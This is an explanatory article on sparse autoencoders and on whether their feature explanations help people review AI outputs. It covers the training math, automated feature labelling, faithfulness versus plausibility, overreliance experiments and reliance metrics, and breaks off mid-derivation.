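# Do sparse autoencoder explanations help human reviewers?

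## What a sparse autoencoder explanation is and who reads it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, such as a language model. The larger network represents text as long lists of numbers that people can't read. The SAE reconstructs each list using only a few of its many units. Researchers call these units features, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script, mentions of hostages, or basketball scores.

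Several groups now propose showing features to people who must judge an AI system, such as an instructor whose software flags an essay as machine-written, a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis, or an engineer deciding whether a classifier is fit for use. They hope these reviewers will accept the system's good answers and reject its bad ones more often than reviewers who see only the answers. Few studies have tested this on people. Following a single explanation from the numbers inside a model to the reviewer's screen makes it clearer what a test would have to cover.

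### From internal activity to features

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a visual tool for inspecting models that sort texts into classes. The example model sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. It splits each article into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers. At the layer Kerrigan and colleagues inspected, the model represents each token as 768 numbers.

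A person learns little from reading those 768 numbers one by one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The proposed cause is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, which amounts to a direction in the space of possible activity. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the concepts from this mixture. That should be possible if only a few concepts are present at any moment, which is why the autoencoder has to be sparse.

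Write $x$ for the 768 numbers that belong to one token. The encoder turns them into a longer list $z$, with one number for each feature. Kerrigan and colleagues used 6,144 features, eight times the length of the input. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard encoder as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

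$W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is a table of weights with 6,144 rows and 768 columns, the two $b$ terms are fixed offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The entry $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$: how strongly that feature responds to this token. The decoder then goes the other way and rebuilds the original numbers as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{pre}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

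Each $d_i$ is a list of 768 numbers that gives the direction for feature $i$. The autoencoder might represent a token in a match report as a large amount of one direction, a little of seven others and none of the rest. Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to reduce the reconstruction loss $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$, which is the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones.

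If trained on that loss alone, the autoencoder could use many of its 6,144 features at once to copy the 768 input numbers almost perfectly, and no single feature would need to mean anything. Designers therefore force most activations to zero, in one of two ways.

The older way adds a penalty on the activations themselves:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

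The last term is the sum of all the activations, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the designer chooses. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses a version of this method on image patches, turning 768 numbers into 8,192 features with $\lambda$ set to 0.01. The method's drawback is that it also shrinks the activations that stay above zero. If a single active feature has a direction of length one, a correct activation of $a$ and a computed activation of $z$, the loss is $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$. This is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, so the feature looks weaker than it is.

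Gao and colleagues recommend the alternative, TopK. The encoder computes all the values, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. This removes the need for a penalty in the loss, which also removes the shrinking, and the designer sets the number of active features directly instead of searching for the right $\lambda$. In their tests TopK also gave better reconstructions for the same number of active features. Kerrigan and colleagues set $k$ to 8, so each token activates 8 features out of 6,144, about 0.13 per cent. Every token gets the same number of features, whether it is a comma or a surname. For this reason, a later variant, described in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), sets one total for a whole batch of tokens.

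Neither formula includes a term for readability or for effect on the model's answer. Training favours directions that rebuild the activity using few features at a time, and researchers found by inspecting these directions that many are readable. The rebuilding also loses information, so a reviewer who reads features is reading only about what the autoencoder kept from one layer. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activity at one layer with the output of their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

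### How a feature gets its description

Training gives each feature an index number but no name. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers run a large body of text through the model, record which tokens activate the feature, and collect the passages where the activation is strongest. Someone then reads the passages and describes what they have in common. Kerrigan and colleagues used this method to summarize one feature in the news classifier as "sports statistics."

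Nobody can write descriptions of millions of features by hand, so a language model usually does it. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, recorded activations over 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they gave a language model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked for a short interpretation. They put the cost at 200 dollars per million features. Descriptions based only on the strongest activations tend to be specific but miss the weaker ones, while using examples from the whole range covers more but can make the description too vague to be useful. In the news classifier, for example, one feature's strongest activations all concern the Space Shuttle, but its weaker ones include mentions of *Star Trek* fans and the verb "shuttled".

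A description can be tested because it is in effect a prediction about which other texts activate the feature. In the test that Paulo and colleagues call detection, a language model receives the description and new excerpts, and has to pick out the excerpts that activate the feature. In fuzzing, a stricter variant, particular tokens are marked and the model has to judge whether the marks are in the right place. The excerpts have to include some that do not activate the feature, because otherwise a description that is too broad can score well. Gao and colleagues recall a unit that responded to "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the description "stop" earned a high score on a test that did not check non-activating texts well enough.

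Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) use the test to select features for the stricter detectors in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. A language model writes a description of each feature in at most 20 words, based on 10 documents, then uses it to sort 50 documents by how strongly each should activate the feature. The score is the correlation between that sorting and the true one, on a scale from −1 to 1, and these detectors use only features that score above 0.7.

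The explanations described so far cover only what activates a feature. Researchers study its effect on the model's output separately, by raising the activation artificially and measuring which words become more likely. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that responds to "cat" and "kitten" but, when amplified, makes the model more likely to produce words such as "cute" and "lovely". The two descriptions did not match for 70.7 per cent of the features that had reliable descriptions of both input and effect. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 model that makes words about reputation more likely but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. A reviewer who reads the explanation "cats" therefore learns what was in the model's input but may still be wrong about how the feature affected the output.

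### What appears on the screen

In SAEfarer, the page for the sports-statistics feature has four parts. One shows snippets of articles, strongest activation first, with a line under each token whose colour shows how strongly the feature responded. A box beneath the snippets lets the user type a sentence and see whether the feature responds. A table called a confusion matrix counts the articles that activate the feature by their true class and the class the model predicted, and it shows a strong link between this feature and correct Sports predictions. The last part plots the model's average probability for each class against the feature's activation, and the probability for Sports stays high at every activation level.

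Other tools arrange the material differently. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, shows the passages that activate a feature alongside the words that the feature makes more or less likely. Bricken and colleagues built two displays. One has a page for each feature, and the other shows every feature active on each token of a given text.

The display that starts from a text is closer to what a reviewer of a single case needs, but it can include more features than any reviewer will read. At eight features per token, a 40-token article can activate up to 320 different features, so somebody has to choose a rule for picking the handful to show. That rule is part of the explanation, even though the reviewer never sees it.

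### Three kinds of judgement

Some reviewers have to judge a single output. Dugan and colleagues have in mind an instructor or editor whose detector has flagged a text as machine-written. Their detector reaches its verdict by adding up the weighted activations of the features that passed the description test. The explanation lists the features that contributed most, with their descriptions, and the instructor can check that list against the essay. Because the detector computes its verdict only from these features, the list identifies what drove the verdict. The sports-statistics feature, by contrast, may not have influenced the news classifier's output, because that classifier doesn't use the autoencoder. The detector's design also did not reduce accuracy on unfamiliar text. On one held-out test set, a version with retrained autoencoders reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases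 and false alarms, out of 100) of 92.2, against 75.2 for an opaque detector built on the same language model. These figures are for the detector working alone, without an instructor.

The same task is harder in medicine. In *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model advising on a patient with acute heart failure while the screen lists active features such as "interstitial edema" and "cardiomegaly on chest x-ray". A doctor could check these against the chart. Metzger and colleagues stress that such features are tools for auditing an answer after the fact and do not establish that the recommendation is correct or safe.

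SAEfarer is most useful for a different job, finding patterns in a model's errors, which usually falls to the engineer who maintains the model. If she wants to know why the classifier files technology stories under Business, she selects Business as the predicted class and Sci/Tech as the true one. The tool then sorts the features by the share of their articles on which the model made that mistake. An article counts towards a feature if even one token activates it weakly, which lets in some noise. The engineer can check each feature by reading the articles behind it, so a misleading one wastes some of her time. The risk is greater for the instructor with a flagged essay, because a misleading feature may go straight into a decision about a student.

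The broadest judgement is about a whole model, such as whether to deploy it or whether it has learned something it should not have. Kerrigan and colleagues suggest looking at the features that go with each prediction to see whether the model has learned sensible concepts. For larger models, the concern is often a particular kind of behaviour. Shu and colleagues recount that Anthropic found that its Claude 3 Sonnet model has a feature for sycophantic praise, which activates strongly on phrases like "a generous and gracious man". A reviewer who finds such a feature knows where to look, but can conclude much less from not finding one, because the autoencoder leaves out so much and some features rarely activate. In one large autoencoder that Paulo and colleagues examined, 15 per cent of the features never activated over 10 million tokens.

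### Faithful and plausible

In all three settings, readers may believe an explanation because it makes sense, even if it is false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties, neither of which implies the other. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer, and plausible if people find it convincing.

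Jacovi and Goldberg describe an invented system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answer. When the answer is right, the system highlights random content words. When the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation. The highlights have nothing to do with how the model works, so the explanation is entirely unfaithful. Users still make better decisions with it, because the sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers. Better decisions therefore do not prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that readers' approval does not prove it either, because a person who could recognize a faithful explanation by looking would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, for example when a judge takes a predicted risk of reoffending, and the reasons attached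 to it, at face value.

Researchers have not settled how to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that every test relies on a proxy, since nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, and that verdicts can change with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, rather than simply whether it is faithful. That standard suits features, because a description that holds for strong activations but fails for weak ones may be good enough for an engineer looking for errors but not for judging a contested accusation of cheating.

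### What has to go right

The users of the invented highlighter benefit by luck. For a reviewer to benefit from what a feature explanation actually reports, four things have to be true at once:

1. The feature matters to the output.
2. The description fits the feature.
3. The reader understands the description.
4. The reader decides better because of it.

Showing that a feature affects the model's output takes an experiment. The sports-statistics feature goes together with Sports predictions, but Kerrigan and colleagues caution that their rankings show only correlation. The direct test is to remove the feature and run the rest of the model without it. When Bricken and colleagues did this with a feature for Arabic script, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024), a study of models trained on artificial languages,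 reports that most of the features it found had no causal effect on the model's computation. A reviewer would find features that closely match the input the most natural to read, but *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) reports that these often work poorly for changing what a model writes, even when they look relevant to the topic.

A description fits a feature better when the feature is strongly active. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the text that Bricken and colleagues used, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which their Arabic-script feature is active. It accounts for 98 per cent of the strongest activations and 25 per cent of the weakest. A reviewer who reads "Arabic script" beside a weak activation will therefore usually be misled, even though the description is good by ordinary standards. Bricken and colleagues say they picked this feature because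 it was easy to analyse, so descriptions of typical features are likely to fit less well.

Readers differ in how they understand an explanation. Metzger and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin", which one physician might label myocardial infarction and another unstable angina, a different diagnosis. If experts can disagree about how to label a feature, readers can also disagree about what the label means, and a snippet cut from its article gives them little help.

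The last condition can fail even when the other three hold. Suppose the news classifier files a story about a football club's debts under Sports instead of Business, and the screen shows the sports-statistics feature. The feature did drive the prediction, its description is accurate, and the editor understands it. She may notice that the model relied on two match results in the opening paragraph, and correct the label. Or she may think sports statistics are a reasonable basis for the label Sports, and be more likely to let the mistake through than if she had seen only the label.

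## Three views on whether these explanations help

Researchers disagree about whether features would help an editor like this one. Some expect her to catch more mistakes because she can see what the model detected and check it quickly. Others expect her to trust any label more when it comes with a reason. A third group thinks features are better suited to finding patterns across thousands of articles than to judging one. There seems to be no randomized trial of how SAE features affect decisions, so all three views rely on evidence from related settings.

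### Named concepts make an answer cheaper to check

The usual way to explain a model's answer is to mark the parts of the input that influenced it. Two methods, LIME and SHAP, change the input piece by piece, run the model again and score each piece by how much the answer changes. Metzger and colleagues accept that such scores can show whether a model used key information or something spurious, but think they offer little insight into how the model reached its decision. Suppose a tool highlights the word "discharge" in a hospital record. The doctor can't tell whether the model took it to mean the patient going home or a wound leaking, but she could if the explanation included a feature described as "wound drainage".

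Metzger and colleagues make similar criticisms of two other kinds of explanation. In a medical-coding study they cite, attention scores, which show how strongly a model weighs each token, highlighted irrelevant words, while sparse autoencoders gave explanations better grounded in the model's workings. They also warn that when a language model writes out its reasoning, the result may only be the account that best fits the answer.

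Once a concept has a name, the reviewer can look for it. If a model recommends an unsafe drug, an analysis of its internal activity might show whether it ignored an allergy in the record or followed a false association from its training. In the heart-failure example, Metzger and colleagues think the answer is more credible if features for "elevated NT-proBNP" (a blood marker of heart strain) and reduced pumping on ultrasound are also active, since a doctor can look up both results. They also suggest that features could reveal explanatory factors that would otherwise take a long chart review to find. However, physicians have to label the features first, which Metzger and colleagues concede may add to physicians' workload in the short term.

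Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the same case outside medicine. They expect an auditor who can look inside a network to be much better at finding rare but serious errors than one who can only test its behaviour. They also describe a dashboard that shows ordinary users which internal features are influencing a chatbot's answers during a chat. It "might help users spot AI errors", they write, or warn them when a safety-related feature activates. They say such transparency also helps users trust a system to the right degree. They report no tests of these claims.

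### When a reviewer bothers to check

A readable concept helps only if the reviewer looks at it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people choose whether to engage with a task or simply accept an AI's answer. Engaging means doing the task alone or verifying the answer, which takes time and mental effort. Accepting takes almost no effort but lets errors through. They argue that people weigh the effort and the risk of error against what a correct result is worth to them, often without being aware of it. On this account, overreliance is a choice, and making answers easier to check can change it.

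The account could also explain why many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations. In one, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, people estimated the calories in a meal from a photograph, and the explanation listed ingredients whose calories they still had to estimate and add up. People who would skip the work of doing the task will also skip checking the explanation if that takes as much work.

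Vasconcelos and colleagues give no formula, but a simple version shows what follows. Let $p$ be the chance that the AI is wrong, $q$ the share of its errors that a check catches, $B$ the value of catching an error, measured in the reviewer's time, and $c$ the time the check takes. Checking is worthwhile when

$$p\,q\,B > c$$

For example, a hospital clerk might approve the billing codes that an AI assigns to patient records. The AI gets one code in five wrong, and comparing a code with the full record takes two minutes and catches every error. If catching an error is worth five minutes to the clerk, a check is worth $0.2 \times 300 = 60$ seconds on average but takes 120, so she approves every code without checking. If the screen then starts naming the concepts behind each code, and checking them takes twenty seconds and also catches every error, a check is still worth 60 seconds but takes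 only 20, so she will check every code.

If the quick check catches only half the errors, it is still worthwhile for the clerk, because it gains her 30 seconds and takes 20. But a more careful clerk, who values catching an error at fifteen minutes, was already doing the full check for a net gain of 60 seconds. The quick check gives her a net gain of 70 seconds (90 minus 20), so she switches to it. She won't add a full check when the quick one finds nothing wrong, because only one in nine of the codes that pass is still wrong, and the full check would then gain 100 seconds and take 120.

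| Value of catching an error | Errors approved per 100 codes, without the explanation | Errors approved per 100 codes, with the quick check |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20 (no check) | 10 |
| 15 minutes | 0 (full check) | 10 |

The same explanation halves the careless clerk's errors but leads the careful clerk to make errors she didn't make before. A quick check therefore helps only if it catches most of what a slow one would, or if nobody was doing the slow one. The second condition probably holds in many workplaces, but it has to be confirmed in each one.

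Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with 731 online workers, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. The highlighted route made no difference to overreliance on small mazes, 10 squares by 10, as predicted. It reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, 50 by 50, but made no clear difference on the middle size, where the researchers had expected a reduction.

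They then made the explanation harder to use by writing the same route out in words ("left, up, right, up"). People who read these directions accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted route, and about as many as people with no explanation. A further version coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw it. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

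These experiments are good evidence that easy checks can change behaviour. They are weaker evidence about feature explanations, because anyone can see that a line through a wall is an error. Some errors in feature explanations might be almost as easy to see. If the screen shows "elevated NT-proBNP" and the patient never had that blood test, the doctor can spot the error in a few seconds. In the story about the football club's debts, however, the match results are in the article. The mistake lies in the step from those results to the label Sports, so no feature on the screen looks out of place. More generally, Vasconcelos acknowledged in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that developers have few explanation techniques that take much less work to verify than doing the task by hand.

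Some designers try to help by building the features into the model itself, as in the detector of machine-written text. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, do the same for a reward model, which scores a chatbot's responses as a stand-in for human preferences during training. Their system, SARM, computes the score as a weighted sum of activations:

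$$r = \sum_i z_i\, w_i$$

A feature with a positive weight $w_i$ raises the score and one with a negative weight lowers it. The published examples include a feature for calculations and programming (weight 0.0008) and one for ethical considerations (weight 0.0007). An engineer can change what the model rewards by changing a weight, without affecting the scores of responses on which that feature is inactive.

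The formula guarantees that the listed features produced the score, but not that a person can absorb them. Zhang and colleagues set the number of active features to 3/64 of the length of the model's internal list, so a list of 4,096 numbers would give 192 active features for each response. Their experiments test whether the features are interpretable, whether changing the weights shifts the model's preferences, and whether the design reduces performance. None of them measures whether reading the features helps a person judge responses. The claim that SARM is readable is therefore about its construction and the descriptions that GPT-4o wrote for its features.

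### Explanations raise acceptance, right or wrong

Sceptics start from experiments with other kinds of explanation, which Vasconcelos and colleagues review in a paper that looks for an exception. In their summary, overreliance is the most common error when people decide with an AI's help. When people and the AI are about equally accurate, people shown explanations have not made better decisions than people shown only the AI's answer. Explanations also appear to make people accept more of the AI's answers, both correct and incorrect, even when humans wrote the explanations. On cases the AI got wrong, people did worse than they would have done without it.

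Researchers have proposed that the mere presence of an explanation may raise trust, or may anchor people to the AI's answer so that they stop looking for another. Neither effect requires anyone to read the explanation closely, and if either occurs, a better explanation could strengthen it by being more convincing.

Sceptics can also account for many of the studies in which explanations seemed to help, because the AI in those studies was often more accurate than the people. Suppose the AI answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and an explanation raises the share of its answers that people accept by ten percentage points, equally for right and wrong answers. People then make eight more correct decisions where the AI is right and two fewer where it is wrong, so their accuracy rises by six points. They are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their accuracy would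 have risen further if they had been told to accept every answer.

The maze experiments count against part of this argument. If the mere presence of an explanation raised trust, the written directions should have increased overreliance compared with no explanation, but they did not. Vasconcelos and colleagues draw that conclusion themselves, from an exploratory analysis. But they also designed the study to keep trust from affecting the results, by calling the AI's answers "suggestions", reminding participants that they could reject them, and giving no figure for the AI's accuracy. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system is unlikely to introduce it to its doctors this cautiously.

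SAE features add a source of error that the mazes did not have. Vasconcelos and colleagues made every highlighted route match the AI's answer, so participants never had to wonder whether the explanation was wrong. A second model usually writes a feature's description, so the reviewer has to question the answer, the first model's reasons for it, and the second model's summary of those reasons.

For example, Zhang and colleagues list one of SARM's features under the heading "Calculations and programming". GPT-4o's full description of the feature also includes "narrative elements with a technical or structured theme", followed by a statement that there are no significant deviations from the pattern. A reviewer who saw only the heading would not expect the feature to respond to a story.

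The more features a screen shows, the more likely it is that at least one description is wrong. If it shows five, and each description independently has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 59 per cent. A wrong description may also be hard to spot, because a language model writes fluently whether or not its description is accurate. Using human experts instead doesn't remove the problem, since physicians can disagree about the same feature. Metzger and colleagues recommend keeping the labels of several raters, reporting how far they agree, and showing the disagreement in the model's results. That would be more honest, but the extra reading would add to the work of checking, which features are supposed to reduce.

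If these objections are right, designers should put their effort into making people think before they accept an answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment with cognitive forcing functions, such as making people wait before they see the AI's explanation. These reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, meaning that people also accepted fewer of the AI's correct answers. People performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so users may resent the sceptics' remedy.

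### Features are for discovering what nobody thought to look for

The third view grew out of disappointing results on other tasks. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) review two large evaluations in *Position*, a paper urging researchers to use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to discover unknowns. In the first, a classifier trained on SAE features did no better than one trained directly on the language model's internal activity across 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. In the second, which tested 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected the concepts better than the SAE did. Asking a model in plain words to mention a concept also worked better than amplifying the matching feature. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

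Peng and colleagues note that in all these tasks the researcher names the concept in advance. Features are at a disadvantage in such tasks because a classifier may need information that the autoencoder loses. Features have succeeded in tasks where the researcher has an outcome and wants to know which concepts are associated with it. Those concepts may already be familiar. For example, a newspaper editor knows what surprise is but may not know that it predicts clicks on her headlines.

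Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, built a method for this kind of search, called HypotheSAEs. It takes a set of texts with an outcome attached, such as headlines and how often people clicked on them, and works in three steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder turns the embedding of each text (a list of numbers that represents the whole text) into a small set of active features.
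2. A regression with a penalty on the number of features picks out those that best predict the outcome.
3. A language model describes each chosen feature, and the description becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines which mention being surprised or shocked get more clicks.

A language model then marks which texts in a new set contain the described concept, and the researcher tests whether those texts had the predicted outcome. Movva and colleagues did this for headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. Of their 60 hypotheses, 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for each of the three other methods they tested. For example, headlines with a question addressed directly to the reader got fewer clicks.

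The method tolerates imperfect descriptions, and Movva and colleagues show by how much. Let $Z$ be 1 when a feature is active on a text and 0 otherwise, let $\hat{Z}$ be 1 when the text contains the described concept, and let $Y$ be the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictive strength of the feature is the gap in average outcome between texts that activate it and texts that do not:

$$S(Z) = \big|\,E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]\,\big|$$

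The strength of the description, $S(\hat{Z})$, has the same form. The two can differ by only so much:

$$\big|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)\big| \le \frac{1-m}{\min\{\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\ \Pr[Z=0]\}}$$

Here $m$ measures how well the description fits. It is the smaller of two shares: how often the feature is active when the concept is present, and how often the concept is present when the feature is active. Suppose a feature has a gap of 0.30, $m$ is 0.9, and both the feature and the concept are absent from 95 per cent of texts. The description's gap is then within 0.11 of the feature's, so it is at least 0.19 and the hypothesis is still worth testing. If $m$ falls to 0.6, the margin grows to 0.42, and the formula no longer rules out a gap of zero for the description.

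That guarantee applies to averages over many texts. With an $m$ of 0.9, up to one activation in ten may come from a text that lacks the concept. This slightly reduces accuracy for a researcher studying thousands of headlines, but an instructor with one flagged essay can't use the formula to determine whether that essay was flagged in error.

Peng and colleagues make the same point without the mathematics. Once a concept has a description, a researcher can search the data for it directly, without the activations, and this later step catches unreliable features. Detection and steering have no such step, so an unreliable feature affects the result immediately. Peng and colleagues don't discuss people who review single cases. One can infer from their argument that features are a poor aid for these reviewers, but the inference is only as strong as the similarity between a reviewer's task and the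 tasks where features did badly.

The comparison is imperfect. A doctor who reads a list of active features hasn't named a concept in advance, so she makes a small discovery when she learns from the screen what the model represented. She can check the patient's chart for an enlarged heart, but she can't use one chart to test whether the model relied on it. An engineer who suspects that a classifier files technology stories under Business because of one feature can test the idea on thousands of articles. Features therefore suit the engineer better, even if both read the same descriptions.

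Other researchers have also looked for unknown patterns. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes "microscope AI", in which scientists train a network on data and then study the network to learn what it found. Researchers have taught top chess grandmasters new concepts extracted from the program AlphaZero. Sharkey and colleagues caution that most scientists lack the mix of skills that microscope AI requires. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends generating and testing hypotheses in large numbers. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the selection step of HypotheSAEs to account for background conditions the researcher chooses, such as a speech's period. A pattern in the whole collection can vanish or reverse within one period.

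The same approach can help people who judge AI systems, provided they are judging the system as a whole. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares how models write, and one of its hypotheses is that requests for more context appear more often in Grok-4's responses than in GPT-5's. Peng and colleagues cite work that searched the human ratings used to train chatbots and found that raters often preferred toxic responses, which an auditor might never have thought to test for. They suggest searching in the same way for whatever influences the decisions of a language model that screens job applicants. Existing audits of such models test only for a few demographic details chosen beforehand.

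Peng and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that a tool for discovery matters less than they claim, because the most important problems involve known concepts, such as stopping a model from flattering its users. They answer that many fields have questions about unknown concepts. The second is that they distinguish too sharply between tasks with known and unknown concepts, because newer methods are improving at the former. They largely accept this objection. If features became reliable enough for detection, reviewers' main reason not to use them on single cases would weaken.

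A hospital that already knows what its doctors need to check can instead use a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a set of named concepts and then computes its answer from them alone. Experts choose the concepts before training, so nobody has to work out afterwards what a feature means. However, doctors can't use the model to discover a concept that the experts left out.

### Where the views part

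The disagreement comes down to five questions that experiments can answer.

1. **Are the descriptions accurate?** If reviewers are to save time on single cases, a description has to hold for the case on the screen, including when the feature is only weakly active. Researchers looking for patterns need it to hold on average. Sceptics expect it to fail often enough to mislead.

2. **Can people use the tools?** Twenty seconds of checking assumes that the reviewer understands the description and knows where to look. An engineer who spends a day with a feature browser may manage this, while a doctor between patients may not.

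3. **Do concepts improve decisions?** The hope for cheaper checking depends on reviewers catching more of the AI's errors without rejecting more of its correct answers. If acceptance rises equally for both, the sceptics are right, even if overall accuracy goes up.

4. **Do reviewers notice wrong explanations?** Maze solvers did when the route went through a wall and the display made this obvious. A false description of a feature has no such mark, and a true description can accompany a wrong answer.

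5. **Do simpler aids do as well?** Features cost money and labour to produce. Metzger and colleagues put the computing for a single medical autoencoder at 1,000 to 4,000 dollars, before any physician has labelled a feature. If highlighted words or a link to the relevant page of the record help reviewers as much, the case for showing them features is weak, even if every description is accurate.

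## How to test whether an explanation improves a decision

Researchers can check a feature's description without recruiting anyone, but answering the other four questions requires participants who make decisions. Participants can overrely on the AI by accepting its answer when it is wrong, or underrely on it by rejecting its answer when it is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors. A more demanding goal is human-AI complementarity, in which the person and the AI together make more correct decisions than either would alone.

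### Measuring reliance

Many experiments count how often people accept the AI's right answers and how often they reject its wrong ones. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that these figures mix influence with coincidence. A doctor who has already settled on pneumonia will agree with an AI that suggests pneumonia, whether or not she relies on it. They therefore ask people for an answer before the advice appears and again afterwards, and count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ. These cases give two ratios:

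$$\text{Relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switches to correct advice}}{\text{cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice}}$$

$$\text{Relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept}}{\text{cases with a right first answer and wrong advice}}$$

Both run from 0 to 1. Low relative AI reliance is a sign of underreliance, and low relative self-reliance is a sign of overreliance.

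Schemmer and colleagues used the ratios in an experiment with 200 online workers, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone saw a classifier's advice, and half the participants also saw LIME highlights of the words that had influenced it. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was correct, participants switched to the advice in 38.87 per cent of cases with highlights and 29.59 per cent without. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 69.45 per cent of cases with highlights and 71.87 per cent without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

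Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.87 per cent as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice, but this is doubtful because people without highlights switched to wrong advice almost as often as to correct advice. With only two possible answers, anyone who abandons a right first answer has switched to the wrong advice, so the 71.87 per cent implies that they switched to wrong advice about 28 per cent of the time. They switched to correct advice about 30 per cent of the time. With highlights, people switched to wrong advice about 31 per cent of the time and to correct advice about 39 per cent of the time. That is a better result for the explanations than either ratio suggests alone, but the evidence for the rise in switching to correct advice was borderline (p = 0.05). People with highlights also did not significantly outperform people working alone, so there was no complementarity.

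The two ratios can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples switched to correct advice more often than people who saw explanations based on features of the input. They also kept correct first answers less often than people who saw no explanation. The intervals are wide (0.3 to 32.9 per cent higher and 1.0 to 24.6 per cent lower), but the pattern is relevant to SAE explanations because displays of SAE features usually include example passages.

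The ratios leave out every case where the person's first answer matches the AI's. If a doctor and an AI both miss a diagnosis, a feature on the screen might lead the doctor to correct the mistake, but neither ratio would count it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, shows that researchers classify this outcome differently. One approach counts it as appropriate reliance, another leaves it unclassified, and a third calls it "beneficial under-reliance". A trial should therefore also report the total number of AI errors people corrected, whatever their first answers were.

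Asking people for their own answer first may also change how they decide. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, cite an experiment in which people made the best decisions when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. This design tests an explanation on people who have already thought about the case. If a hospital's software shows its diagnosis immediately, the trial's software should too. Researchers can then measure decisions separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong, as past research often did, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

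### Two explanations with the same overall accuracy

Suppose that an AI answers 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly. With prediction-only support, reviewers see its answers without explanations and decide correctly on 88 per cent of the cases it gets right and 55 per cent of those it gets wrong. Designers add explanation A for some reviewers and explanation B for others. If $a$ is the share of cases the AI gets right, and $r$ and $w$ are the reviewers' success rates on its right and wrong answers, then

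$$\text{overall accuracy} = a\,r + (1-a)\,w$$

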